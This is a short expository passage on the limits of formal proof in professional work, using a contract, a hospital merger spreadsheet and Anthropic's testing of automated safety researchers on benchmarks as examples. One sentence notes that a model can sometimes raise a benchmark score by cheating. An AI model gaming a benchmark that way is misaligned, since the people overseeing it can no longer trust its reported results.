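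Little professional work can take this form. A lawyer could formalize a contract's payment terms and prove that they never require paying twice, but not that the contract is a good idea. Tests with a clear score are a weaker substitute. Anthropic chose to test automated safety researchers on problems with public benchmarks partly because flawed human judgment can let errors through on tasks that are harder to supervise. But a model can sometimes raise a benchmark score by cheating, which it can't do with a sound proof checker.

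The hospital group can ask for a spreadsheet that recomputes every total from the raw data, but it can't get a proof that merging its emergency departments is wise. It would still have to decide whether the spreadsheet addresses the right question.
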